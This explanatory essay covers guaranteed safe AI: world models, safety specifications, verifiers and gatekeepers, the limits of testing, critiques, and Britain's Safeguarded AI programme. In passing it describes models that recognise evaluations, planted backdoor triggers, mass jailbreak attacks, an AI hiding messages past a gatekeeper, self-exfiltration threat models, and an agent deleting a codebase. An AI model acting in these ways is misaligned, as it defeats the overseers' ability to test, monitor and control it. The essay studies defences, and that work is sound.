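# Guaranteed safe AI as a research programme: its goals, its assumptions and the case for accelerating it

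## What a guaranteed safe AI system is

Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) is a family of approaches to AI safety. Before anyone uses an AI system in a critical setting, these approaches try to establish a numerical upper limit on the chance that it does something unacceptable, with a supporting argument that an outsider can check. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and fifteen colleagues named the family in May 2024, in the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their Definition 3.1 applies the term only to an AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states formally which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes how far the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

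The guarantee is therefore always conditional. If the system's environment behaves in a way the world model allows, the probability that the system violates the specification is at most some number p. Engineers make the same kind of promise when they say a bridge will stand for a given number of years if its load never exceeds a given weight.

Most of the ingredients are older than the name. Christian Szegedy had worked on getting machines to translate ordinary mathematics into a form that a computer can check, Jeannette Wing on formal methods for trustworthy AI, Sanjit Seshia on "verified AI", and Stuart Russell on AI systems with provable properties. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, wanted powerful hardware to refuse any program that arrives without a proof of its own compliance. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a British government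 research programme, proposed a checkpoint, built with AI help, around autonomous systems in places such as electricity grids. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, began from the danger of an AI that is confidently wrong about the harm an action could do. Several of these people met at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and noticed how much their plans had in common, as the co-author Ben Goldhaber recalls in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*

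In the same interview, Goldhaber and Nora Ammann, another co-author, explain the framework using the example of a self-driving car. A simplified version with made-up numbers shows all the parts. The car follows a lorry down a motorway, both at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour). A large neural network chooses when to accelerate and brake, and nobody can say in detail how it chooses.

### The world model

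For this car the world model can be a few lines of Newtonian mechanics. It includes the gap between the vehicles, their speeds and three limits: the lorry never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared, the car can always reach at least 6, and the car's brakes take effect within half a second of the lorry's. It leaves out scenery, engines and other traffic.

This model is a document outside the neural network, which people can read and dispute. It is separate from any representation of the road that the network formed in training. Ammann stresses this in the interview because people often ask whether AI systems "have world models" and wrongly assume the answer bears on GS AI.

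The model also need not be exact. It has to be sound, which means that it must include everything that can really happen. A sound over-approximation may include more than that. If it allows for a lorry braking at 8, even though perhaps no lorry on this road could brake that hard, the car keeps a longer distance than it needs, which is less efficient but no less safe. A model that capped the lorry at 5 would be tighter, but its guarantee would fail if a lorry braked at 7. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one co-author, gives the example of a temperature. The claim that it will stay below 50 degrees can be accurate without specifying what it will be. The reply uses this to answer the complaint that a model would need complete data about initial conditions. A deterministic model needs such data to predict one exact future, but they are often unnecessary for showing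 that a quantity stays within limits.

The car example also shows two sorts of uncertainty. Fleet records might give a decent estimate of how often tyres burst, so a burst tyre can enter the model with a probability. Whether this particular lorry driver will brake in the next minute is another matter. The model assigns no probability to it and simply allows every deceleration from 0 to 8. Uncertainty of that kind, for which no single probability is justified, is Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Dalrymple wants a modelling language that can hold both at once, and the guarantee he asks for has this shape:

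for every condition C in the family I, P(the trajectory is unsafe, given C) ≤ p.

The family I collects the Knightian unknowns, and the bound has to survive the worst of them. Ordinary chance is averaged within each one.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5. At level 0 there is no explicit model, and assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the design of the AI system. At level 1 the model is a trained black-box simulator. Level 3 requires human experts in the field to have audited the whole of a probabilistic causal model, though machine learning may have helped to write it. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physics. Level 5 uses no world model and instead requires a proof that the property holds in every possible world. Such a proof is conceivable for pure software, such as a sorting program,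 but hard to imagine for a car.

For something as large as a whole electricity grid, Dalrymple's plan is to have AI systems, rather than people, draft such models from scientific papers, engineering drawings and measurements. Teams of humans would review each change, much as programmers review code. There is also work on learning the model directly. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods that measure how far a learned model's abstraction departs from what it abstracts. The later discussion of controllers considers whether models of physical systems can be sound in practice.

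### The safety specification

The car's specification is simply that the gap stays above zero. A fuller one would add limits on sideways acceleration, to keep passengers in their seats, and rules about lane markings. A car should not normally cross a double yellow line, but it should if a pedestrian steps out. Goldhaber uses this example to show why specifications are hard to write.

The world model defines the terms used in the specification. Some properties concern only how an AI system's outputs relate to its inputs, such as the requirement that a tiny change to an image should not change its label. But "no collision" concerns the road, and it has no meaning until a model connects a driving network's commands to the positions of vehicles.

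Dalrymple gives a sample specification that is much more ambitious than the car's. Put into words, it reads:

P(someone comes to harm if the AI controller acts, and would not have if it did nothing) < 1/10,000.

The probability is taken over the unknowns in the world model, and each unknown has the same value in both halves of the comparison, so the specification counts only the harm that the controller causes. A controller that stands by during an accident that would have happened anyway therefore satisfies it. That may or may not be what the people concerned want, but the formula at least makes the choice explicit. "Harm" and "doing nothing" still need definitions in the terms of the model. "Doing nothing" is clear enough for a drone on the ground but much less clear for a car travelling at 30 metres per second.

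A specification need not capture everything that people value. More often it defines states that the system must not enter, while a separate requirement defines what the system is for. Verification then becomes what control engineers call a reach-avoid problem, in which the system must reach its goal without entering the forbidden states. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the approach suits fields with solid science and little chaotic behaviour, but not chatbots, because a formal account of safe conversation seems out of reach.

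The position paper's scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7. Level 0 is no specification, and the middle levels range from criteria that a trained model applies, or that someone has written in ordinary language, to formal statements that people have written and audited. Level 7 is a complete encoding of everything humans might want in all contexts. The car's specification is well below level 7 and does not need to reach it.

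People still have to set one number, p. Ammann treats the specification and the acceptable level of risk as the two places where a society, rather than a research team, could decide what it will tolerate.

### The verifier

It remains to show that the gap never closes. Suppose that the lorry brakes as hard as the model allows. It stops in 30²/(2 × 8) = 56.25 metres. The car covers 15 metres before its brakes bite and then at most 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres, which makes 90. The difference is 33.75 metres. If the car starts braking from any greater distance, no behaviour that the model permits ends in a collision. For two vehicles at the same speed v, the same working gives a minimum gap of

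v/2 + v²/12 − v²/16 = v/2 + v²/48.

At 20 metres per second that comes to a little over 18 metres.

This is a small example of formal verification. A test would try some decelerations, perhaps a great many, but the algebra covers them all. Real systems need far longer proofs, and the framework relies on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check. A proof certificate records a proof in a form that a small program can check, so nobody has to trust the person or machine that found it. The checker itself must be simple enough for people to understand thoroughly and verify formally. An AI system with unknown motives can then search for the proof, because the checker will reject any argument with a gap in it. Tegmark and Omohundro base their case on this point, since a machine cannot prove a falsehood, however intelligent it is.

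Some certificates are logical proofs, written in a proof assistant such as Lean, which is software that checks each step mechanically. Others are mathematical functions, such as a barrier certificate, which assigns a number to every state of a system so that safe starting states score above zero, unsafe states score below it, and no permitted movement crosses zero. The car's spare distance, meaning the actual gap minus the minimum gap, is a barrier certificate as long as the car brakes when that distance runs out. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 rewriting of Dalrymple's thesis, is especially hopeful about certificates that a neural network learns, for systems where nobody could write the function by hand. She also notes that as proof-finding becomes automatic, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which humans have to read with care.

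### Yes or no, at most one per cent, probably about one per cent

Guarantees differ in strength, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* separates three kinds.

A yes-or-no proof can show, for example, that two subsystems will never run at the same time, or that the car will never touch the lorry. The result is still about the model, but it holds there without exception.

A sound bound allows for failure but sets an upper limit on its probability. The reply's example is a guarantee that some component has at most a 1 per cent chance of getting hotter than 15°C while it operates. The true figure may be 0.2 or 0.9 per cent, but given the model, the proof rules out anything above 1 per cent. Once the car's model includes burst tyres, a bound of this kind is the strongest guarantee possible, because a burst tyre can defeat any braking rule.

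The weakest kind is an estimate produced by a method that is proven to settle at a correct bound, given enough computing. The proof does not show that the estimate available today is correct. For example, a program might sample thousands of imaginary motorway journeys and report a 1 per cent chance of an accident. If it has not yet sampled a journey in which a third vehicle cuts in, its estimate leaves out a whole class of accidents, and nothing in the output reveals the omission. More computing makes the estimate more trustworthy, but the proof does not establish how much is enough.

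The position paper rates verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. The lower levels consist of more or less thorough testing, levels 6 and 7 are convergent estimates, levels 8 and 9 are sound bounds, and level 10 is outright proof. Even a weak guarantee therefore requires at least level 6. Proponents think the levels below that are not enough, for reasons given in the next section. A high mark on one scale does not make up for a zero on another. A flawless proof about a simulator that nobody has examined (10 for the verifier, 1 for the world model) may be worth less than a sound bound relative to a model that experts have checked line by line.

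### What has to pass the check

The guarantees in GS AI usually apply to what an AI system produces. *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in a review of the field, lists code, control systems and policies (rules that pick an action for each situation) as the things to guarantee. The AI that produced them can remain opaque, provided that they pass verification. Readers who know AI mainly through large language models tend to assume that GS AI means proving theorems about such a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that fix its behaviour. This is possible but less usual.

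The gatekeeper enforces this by letting an AI system's output take effect only after verification. For the car, the gatekeeper could check each output separately. The network proposes an action ten times a second, and the gatekeeper calculates whether the car would still have room to stop afterwards. If so, the action goes through. If not, or if the calculation takes too long, a backup controller takes over, a much simpler program that only brakes safely. Engineers call this arrangement the black-box simplex architecture. Its advantage is that engineers only have to prove at each step that the backup could still stop the car safely after the proposed action, rather than prove that the network drives well. If a check fails, the backup can still stop the car, because the check at the previous step has already established this.

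The alternative is to verify a whole policy or program once, before use, and the agendas differ about what that program would be. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful verified programs will mostly not be neural networks, which look too messy inside for proof. In their scheme, neural networks discover knowledge and algorithms, and AI then rewrites these as conventional code that carries its own proof. Dalrymple wants to deploy neural networks trained in a special way that makes them easy to verify. A third option is to verify only the software around the AI. *Containment Verification* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof for such software. The proof covers every action the AI could express through the interface, so it holds however the AI behaves.

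A gatekeeper that checks only safety may accept many different outputs. A hostile AI system could use its choice among them to get something past the gatekeeper, such as a hidden message in the details of an engineering design. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, which limits its influence to one bit. Few engineering problems have a unique solution as usually posed, so people would have to specify them tightly enough that only one remains. The paper also allows a looser version that only caps how much information the choice can carry.

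### How long a guarantee lasts

Everything so far assumes that the world model is right. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues offer a simple formula for what happens when it is only nearly right. Suppose that at each step, whatever has happened before, the real world does something the model rules out with probability at most e. A policy that is proved safe in the model stays safe at least until the first such surprise. The chance of getting through one step without a surprise is at least 1 − e, through two steps at least (1 − e)², and in general

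P(safe for n steps) ≥ (1 − e)ⁿ.

Even if the model holds 99.9 per cent of the time at each step (an e of 0.001), the bound over 1,000 steps is only about 0.37. With an e of 0.000001, it is 0.999. To keep the bound at 99 per cent, the number of steps can be at most roughly 0.01/e, which is ten steps in the first case and ten thousand in the second.

The time this covers depends on the length of a step. A car that decides ten times a second gets through 1,000 steps in 100 seconds, while a planner that issues an hourly schedule takes nearly six weeks, though a longer step also leaves more room for surprise and so tends to mean a larger e. The bound is pessimistic because many surprises do no damage. For example, a lorry that brakes at 8.5 violates the model but may not cause a collision. The bound is also optimistic in taking e as given, since e can't be proved inside the model and has to be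 estimated from experience of the real road. If the specification tolerates a failure probability of p over the whole period, p must be subtracted from the bound as well.

The practical response is to limit how long a guarantee lasts and check the system while it runs. A runtime monitor compares sensor readings with the values possible under the model. If the car brakes at 4 on an icy morning when the model's minimum is 6, the monitor signals the mismatch and the car switches to a more cautious mode that assumes less grip. The position paper also suggests giving a guarantee an expiry date, so that the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again within a fixed period.

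### What has to be true

A motorway with two vehicles is a simple case. The approach will matter for powerful AI in important settings only if six further things are true.

1. People can build world models of those places that are sound, and not so cautious that they forbid everything useful.
2. Safety there can be put into a formal specification. Dalrymple planned a third of the 2024 programme as an answer to people who say it cannot.
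3. Somebody, or some machine, can find proofs for systems of realistic size, and quickly enough to keep up as those systems change.
4. AI can do much of the modelling and proving before it becomes too dangerous to use for the purpose. Ammann states the bet as AI that greatly speeds up formal methods without anyone having to trust it blindly, and adds that how much help it gives still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.
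5. An AI system behind a gatekeeper stays useful enough to compete with one that has none.
6. Someone chooses such systems or requires them, whether a customer, a regulator, an insurer or a group of governments that do not trust each other.

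## Why proponents want the work accelerated

Nobody has shown that all six of these claims are true, but proponents still want governments and companies to invest heavily in the work soon. Their argument has five steps.

1. AI systems are entering settings where a failure can kill people or cut off essential services.
2. Such settings call for very low failure rates. Testing cannot establish rates that low, least of all when somebody is attacking the system or when the system can recognise a test.
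3. A guarantee relative to a sound world model could establish them.
4. World models, specifications and verifiers take years to build.
5. The investment therefore has to come before the need.

In their position paper, Dalrymple and colleagues point to aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where developers must make the case for safety before anyone uses the product. They want AI developers to meet the same requirement once their systems pass some threshold of risk or capability.

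Few people dispute the proponents' premise that AI is entering critical settings, though the rest of their argument needs more scrutiny. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a research agenda drawn from interviews and a workshop with security experts, describes organisations putting AI into software development, infrastructure management and national security faster than they can secure it. It cites 2025 World Economic Forum figures showing that only 37 per cent of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deployment.

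### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that a system fails with a fixed probability p in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that a clean record leaves open at the usual 95 per cent confidence, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p this gives p ≈ 3/n.

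A hundred clean trials leave open a failure rate of about 3 per cent, and a million leave open three in a million.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that fails once in a million miles on average still has a 37 per cent chance of covering a million miles without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, we can conclude only that the rate is at most three in a million, and lowering that limit to one would take three million miles without a failure. ("Probably" is true in a weak sense, since someone who initially thought every rate equally likely could now put the chance of a rate below one in a million at 63 per cent.) The correction helps their case, since it makes testing look worse.

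Stricter standards would be impractical to verify by testing. If a regulator allowed at most one dangerous failure in a billion hours, the developer would need three billion hours of testing without a failure. A thousand copies of the system running day and night would take about 340 years to complete them. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours, and strictly speaking, a new version of the software would restart the count. A million copies in a simulator could finish in about four months, but the result would be only as good as the simulator, which is itself a world model, and often one that nobody has examined.

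Engineers can support stronger safety claims with fewer tests by building in redundancy. By Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, if two components each fail at most once in n trials, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² trials. Three thousand clean trials of a camera and three thousand of a radar would then support a joint failure rate of around one in a million, while testing the pair directly would take three million trials. This calculation depends on independence, but heavy snow can blind both sensors at once. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI agents with similar training data are likely to share blind spots, which makes them poor checks on each other.

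The calculation also depends on the trials resembling real use. Other drivers may start cutting in front of self-driving cars once they learn how readily the cars brake, and miles driven before that change would then be poor evidence of the cars' safety.

Attackers break the assumption completely, because they do not pick inputs at random. If one prompt in a trillion unlocks a dangerous behaviour, a million random tests have a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it, while an attacker who searches cleverly may find it in an afternoon. Dalrymple and colleagues note that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They add that someone could plant a trigger in a model and make it cryptographically hard to detect. More recently, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research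 Priorities*, report a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems, although developers have made such attacks much more laborious.

Some models can now also tell when they are being tested. When Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's outputs mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. If a system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, no number of passed tests can put an upper limit on its failure rate in use. The proponents are therefore right about testing, and events since 2024 have strengthened their case.

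### What a guarantee changes

A guarantee still depends on statistics. The previous section used e for the chance, at each step, that something happens which the model rules out, and somebody has to estimate e from experience. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that e is below one in a million takes three million steps without such an event, as before.

A safety proof relies on evidence about the AI's surroundings, whereas testing relies on evidence about the AI itself. Engineers have long measured how hard lorries can brake, and those measurements hold whichever neural network is driving the car behind. They still apply when the network is updated, unlike a record of test miles driven without incident. They also avoid the problem that an AI might behave differently when it detects a test. An attacker can still look for conditions missing from the model of the surroundings, such as a sensor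 failing because it has been dazzled. The proof therefore has an advantage where the surroundings are simpler and better understood than the AI, but that advantage shrinks as they become more complex or less well understood.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, is unimpressed by this trade. Hatfield-Dodds is not opposed to formal methods, and maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million software developers use. But even with a world model and a specification, Hatfield-Dodds argues, someone must still show that the model matches a reality that is partly unknown. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each item would or would not happen.

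Proponents reply that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. This fairly answers the objection that GS AI depends on assumptions, but it does not show that writing them all down mathematically is worth the extra work. Threat modelling also involves writing down assumptions and takes less work, though it does not produce a numerical result.

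### The bridges of the 1870s

Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to illustrate what theory can do for safety. They write that about 25 per cent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering later reduced failures to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. If AI is now at the stage bridge-building had reached in the 1870s, early investment in theory might let society avoid a similar period of failures.

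The modern figure is consistent with engineers' estimates that between 87 and 222 bridges fail in the United States each year. With roughly 600,000 bridges standing, that is between 0.15 and 0.37 per cent of them per decade.

The older figure is much shakier. It comes from a popular history of the Brooklyn Bridge, which puts the losses at about forty bridges a year, or one for every four built. The number forty is credible because George Vose, an engineer of the time, gives it too in *Bridge Disasters in America* (1887), and a later passage of the book counts over two hundred American railway bridges lost in ten years. But a loss of one for every four built would mean that the whole country was building only about 160 bridges a year, when, according to Vose, many large firms measured the bridging they had put up in miles. The true share was probably far below a quarter. The comparison also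 sets new bridges against all standing ones, so it doesn't show the size of the improvement.

Vose's account of why the bridges fell weakens the analogy more than the arithmetic does. Engineers already had the theory. Squire Whipple had introduced an all-metal truss designed on scientific principles as early as 1841, according to Invention & Technology's *The Golden Age Of The Iron Bridge*. Vose writes that in most cases whether a bridge was safe was a matter "of fact and of arithmetic", which meant dividing the load by what a square inch of iron will hold. But nobody was required to do the calculation. Any man could open a bridge works, and local officials bought on price. In one New England case, an engineer told the county commissioners that a design was unsafe and refused to supervise it, but they had it built anyway because it was cheap.

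The worst disaster, the collapse of a railway bridge under an express train at Ashtabula, Ohio, fits the pattern. It killed over eighty passengers. STRUCTURE magazine quotes the jury's finding that the railway had used the bridge for about eleven years, during which any careful inspection by a competent engineer would have discovered the defects. This history supports a duty to use existing knowledge more than it supports funding new theory. Modern data cannot settle whether applying existing knowledge or developing new theory made bridges safer. They show no clear effect of the era of construction or of changes in design and maintenance rules, but the worst bridges of the 1870s had presumably gone long before anyone collected the data.

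A second difficulty is that engineers learned some of their theory from collapses. The Tacoma Narrows bridge in Washington State fell in a moderate wind of 42 miles an hour in November 1940, a few months after it opened. *Invention & Technology* counts the collapse and the 1950 replacement bridge together as a turning point in the design of long suspension bridges. After part of the Mianus River bridge in Connecticut fell, engineers strengthened many similar bridges, according to UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases*.

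The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed because its designers' theory left out what wind could do to such a slender deck, not because it was cheaply or carelessly built. A world model can have a similar omission, and no proof within the model will reveal it. Proponents could answer that the deck had heaved visibly since the bridge opened, and that a runtime monitor should catch this kind of mismatch, so engineers can learn from small surprises before a large one. But a monitor can only do this once the system is running, and with the AI systems that worry proponents most, the first failure might be one from which nobody recovers. That is a good reason to want to avoid a phase of accidents, but it is not evidence that anyone can.

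### Which AI systems the programme is for

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes the approach for systems that could significantly help a malicious person cause large-scale harm, but could not discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A model built on known physics would give little protection against systems that could do the latter. An AI within this range might manipulate anyone who talks to it directly, copy itself out of its developer's computers, or do research that improves itself. Ammann expects present-day evaluations and training methods to be inadequate for such systems. GS AI would contain them without changing their goals, and still get useful work from them.

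Ammann concedes that the approach does not suit open-ended chatbots or tasks that depend on what particular people do. It is better suited to tasks that depend on large numbers of people, because averages are easier to predict. For example, a city's demand for electricity is easier to predict within limits than one customer's mood. Ammann would prefer to use the approach to manage power grids, supply chains and research processes. Each application would be narrow, but people could use the same method to produce many of them, which together could cover a wide range of tasks.

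A commenter on the article, evidently Hatfield-Dodds, challenges a central part of the case for acceleration. The commenter complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether guarantees are feasible, but about current or near-future AI in general when asked why guarantees matter. The complaint has merit, because much of the AI now entering critical organisations consists of assistants and agents that work in ordinary language, where Ammann agrees that formal safety is out of reach.

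A partial answer is to keep the general-purpose AI behind a gatekeeper and release only narrow products that can be checked. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work could still be done under that restriction, but nobody gave an estimate. Until someone does, the urgency of the general problem is only partly a reason to accelerate this solution.

The first commenter also called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. A defender answered that the position paper was less than a year old and that nobody had promised big results by then. That answer was reasonable in early 2025, but it becomes less so each year.

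### Reusable models, public limits and a proposed law

Some of the claimed benefits, such as lower costs, do not depend on containing superhuman AI. A developer who relies on tests has to pay for a thorough set of them with every new system, which creates a constant incentive to cut corners. A world model and specification for a power grid could be reused to verify every later controller of that grid, making each verification much cheaper. Dalrymple and colleagues give no cost figures, and the saving would be smaller where the surroundings change quickly, because the model would need more frequent updates.

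GS AI would also have a political benefit. In other dangerous industries, developers have to state the assumptions behind their claim that a product is safe enough, and a regulator can challenge them. GS AI would make this possible for AI. People with no training in machine learning can argue about whether a one-in-10,000 chance of harm is acceptable, but they can do little to assess a company's private training methods. They would still need experts to tell them whether the formula for "harm" means what they think it means. Proof certificates might also help rivals who do not trust each other (see the section on tamper-evident hardware).

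Partial success would also be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues say that remote kill switches, verified sensors and limits on where a machine may go might work even if the most ambitious plans fail.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark proposes to outlaw artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, unless it comes with provable or at least quantitative safety bounds. The precedent is medicine, where nobody may sell a drug without figures for how many patients will suffer side effects.

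The comparison with drugs supports requiring numerical bounds better than it supports requiring proofs. Drug companies get their figures from trials, using the same statistics as above, and nobody deduces a drug's safety from the laws of chemistry. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate of that reaction is at most about one in a thousand. Tegmark's weaker wording would therefore allow bounds based on testing, and a regulator would have to decide how small a risk is acceptable and what evidence counts. Casper and colleagues find that present methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave, so a strict standard would for now amount to a ban, which Tegmark may well consider a merit.

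### Whether guarded systems can compete

A law of this kind would stop developers from undercutting verified systems by skipping the verification. Without one, verified systems have to compete with unverified ones, and Hatfield-Dodds doubts that they can. Hatfield-Dodds is happy to use the verified conventional software that Tegmark and Omohundro envisage wherever it performs better, but expects machine learning to stay ahead on the tasks it does best. People would keep using it for those tasks, and someone would still have to deal with the risks.

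Tegmark acknowledges that his evidence to the contrary is so far a toy example. He and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers, then used an automatic procedure to study the network and write out its method as a short Python program. They proved in Dafny, a language for verified programming, that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. However, schoolchildren know an algorithm for addition, while nobody has written down an exact one for recognising a face. *Singapore Consensus* (2025), the first edition of the research priorities by Casper and colleagues, gives the example of a physicist who could typically write a program for a newly discovered way of steering a rocket but not for recognising their own mother.

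Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author, gives a better reply in another comment on Ammann's article. He argues that nobody needs to give up machine learning, because a gatekeeper can check a neural network's solutions regardless of how the network found them.

The guarded system may still be less useful. *Toward Safe LLM Agents (2026)*, a survey of 38 studies on formal verification for agents built on language models, describes a "verifier tax". In one study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to tasks being completed safely. The survey reports the same broad pattern in two newer benchmarks. This is thin evidence for Hatfield-Dodds's view.

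Hatfield-Dodds also objects that anyone can turn "tool AI", which answers questions but does not act, into an agent with a few lines of code. The code repeatedly queries the tool for the best action, gets the answer as commands for a robot, and runs them.

Omohundro accepts that the conversion is easy but draws the opposite lesson, that the things agents act on need protection because people will build such agents. A gatekeeper on the robot still checks every command, so the extra code achieves nothing, but anyone with a copy of the tool can leave out a gatekeeper that sits only there. The reply therefore works only for equipment that someone has already secured. Omohundro also worries that models small enough to run on a phone may become capable of serious harm, and a law regulating large data centres would not cover them.

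### Whether to wait, and what else to fund

Even if guarantees are worth having, it may be better to wait before building them. For example, if a team needs five years to model a national grid by hand, but AI tools available in two years will cut the job to one year, a team that waits for the tools will finish in three years, two years ahead of a team that starts now. The faster AI improves, the weaker the case for starting such work by hand now.

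According to the commenter who defended the programme against the charge of vaporware, several researchers in the field think they should sort out the concepts now and leave the laborious formalising to AI. ARIA, the British agency behind Dalrymple's programme, later decided that AI progress had made part of its funding for the programme unnecessary. Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes, points out that help with proofs is not enough, because many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification, and that help will come too late if it requires superintelligence. Ammann expects ordinary AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and produce counterexamples, with human experts checking the result. On either view, early funding does the most good where AI progress will not produce what is needed on its own: modelling languages that handle uncertainty properly,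 ways for people to audit a large model, and agreement on what the specifications should be.

Better formal reasoning may also speed up AI in general. A proof checker can mark any number of attempts automatically and without error, which makes its feedback excellent for training models. Ammann cites language models that learned from such feedback and, within a year, went from solving 26 per cent to 63 per cent of a standard set of mathematical problems, as of early 2025. Such skills are unlikely to be used only in safety research. Casper and colleagues, writing about methods for overseeing very capable AI, warn against work that is done in the name of safety but does not improve safety on balance. It seems right to judge work on formal reasoning by the same test.

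Ammann replies that AI companies are already developing abilities of this type, and that these have not set off a sudden runaway. That is plausible, but it weakens the case for acceleration, because if AI will learn to write proofs whatever safety funders do, their money for that purpose does little good as well as little harm.

Other safety work competes for the same people and money. AI control also tries to use powerful AI without trusting it, but relies on humans and weaker, trusted models to monitor the stronger one. It can therefore cover chat and everyday coding, where nobody can write the specification, though its assurances are looser. Interpretability research tries to understand what happens inside a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that researchers might extract a readable policy from a network and prove things about that directly. They suspect that this will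 often be harder than modelling the AI's surroundings, just as a good way of playing chess is more complicated than the rules. They recommend a portfolio in which cheap methods such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) provide some protection while the slower work goes on. Hatfield-Dodds also favours a portfolio, so the disagreement is about how much each approach should receive.

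### Uptake, and what the incidents add

The agenda by Gekker and colleagues gives a rough idea of the share that security specialists might choose. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society scored the priorities at a workshop, and seven more experts judged how hard each would be. Formal verification came ninth for importance but was not among the ten most cost-effective priorities. In that list, specifications for red-teaming came second and threat modelling of AI systems that attack their own hosts came fifth. This ranking is close to Hatfield-Dodds's order of preference. Few people took part, and three of the paper's authors work for a company that sells red-teaming, as disclosed in the paper.

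These specialists also want to verify less than Dalrymple's programme does. They propose proofs about the computers and networks around an AI agent, which would not involve modelling the physical world. The proofs would show that the agent cannot send out more than a fixed amount of data, that its permissions are enforced, and that the logs of its actions are complete. They think AI-written code may at last make such proofs affordable.

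The two Singapore documents show interest in the approach, but not much growth in that interest. In 2025, "Guaranteed safety by design" had a subsection covering three lines of work: turning learned algorithms into verified code, building world models with formal guarantees, and assembling systems from small verified parts. In 2026, all three appear in one sentence of a short passage on verification, which describes current quantitative methods as neither common nor practical for the most advanced systems. An opening guide to the most urgent research does not mention formal verification, though it lists non-agentic AI, an idea of Bengio's that a later section covers, as a guardrail. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark helped to steer both documents and co-wrote the position paper, so the documents are weak evidence that the approach has persuaded outsiders.

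The academic paper *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes a research direction in which agents build a predictive model and a formally checkable abstraction of it together, as they gain experience. This departs from Ammann's picture by placing the world model inside the agent. In practice the field is less advanced. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, runtime monitoring is the only approach demonstrated in commercial operation, and its guarantees extend one or a few steps ahead. Programs that translate ordinary language into formal specifications usually get the grammar right but often get the meaning wrong, so a proof built on the translation can give false assurance.

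Accidents and attacks have made the subject feel more pressing. In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. Later that year Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model Claude for largely automated cyberattacks. According to Casper and colleagues, new models in 2026 abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities that people found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. These events show that AI now acts in places where mistakes can do serious harm, and the rise in discovered vulnerabilities is a direct argument for software that is provably free of the usual kinds.

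The incidents are much weaker evidence that the full combination of world model, specification and verifier is needed. Blocking the agent from deleting anything without a person's permission, and keeping a backup out of its reach, would have protected the codebase. The attackers were people misusing a model, and a gatekeeper on another company's power grid would not have stopped them, though verified software at their targets might have. Casper and colleagues write that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Vose told the Massachusetts legislature nearly the same thing about bridges in 1887.

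## The British Safeguarded AI programme and its change of course

In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public agency that Parliament created to fund ambitious research, committed £59 million to accelerating work on guaranteed safe AI through Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA borrows its methods from DARPA, the American defence research agency. A single Programme Director runs each programme, usually for three years with a possible two more, and ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the deadline as a way of making directors cut whatever is not working. Dalrymple and his successor, Nora Ammann, have cut a lot from the Safeguarded AI programme.

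The sum is large for this field, but whether Safeguarded AI is the largest practical attempt at GS AI depends on which other programmes count as attempts. ARIA's *Funding* page lists £49.8 million for a sister programme, Scaling Trust, which funds tools that let AI agents deal with one another securely. Part of that money pays for research into provable guarantees.

### The plan of 2024

Dalrymple divided the work into three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would build a language for world models and specifications, and a platform to store them and check proof certificates. A machine-learning organisation would train AI systems to work with these tools. Other teams would try out the results in industries such as energy, clinical trials and telecommunications.

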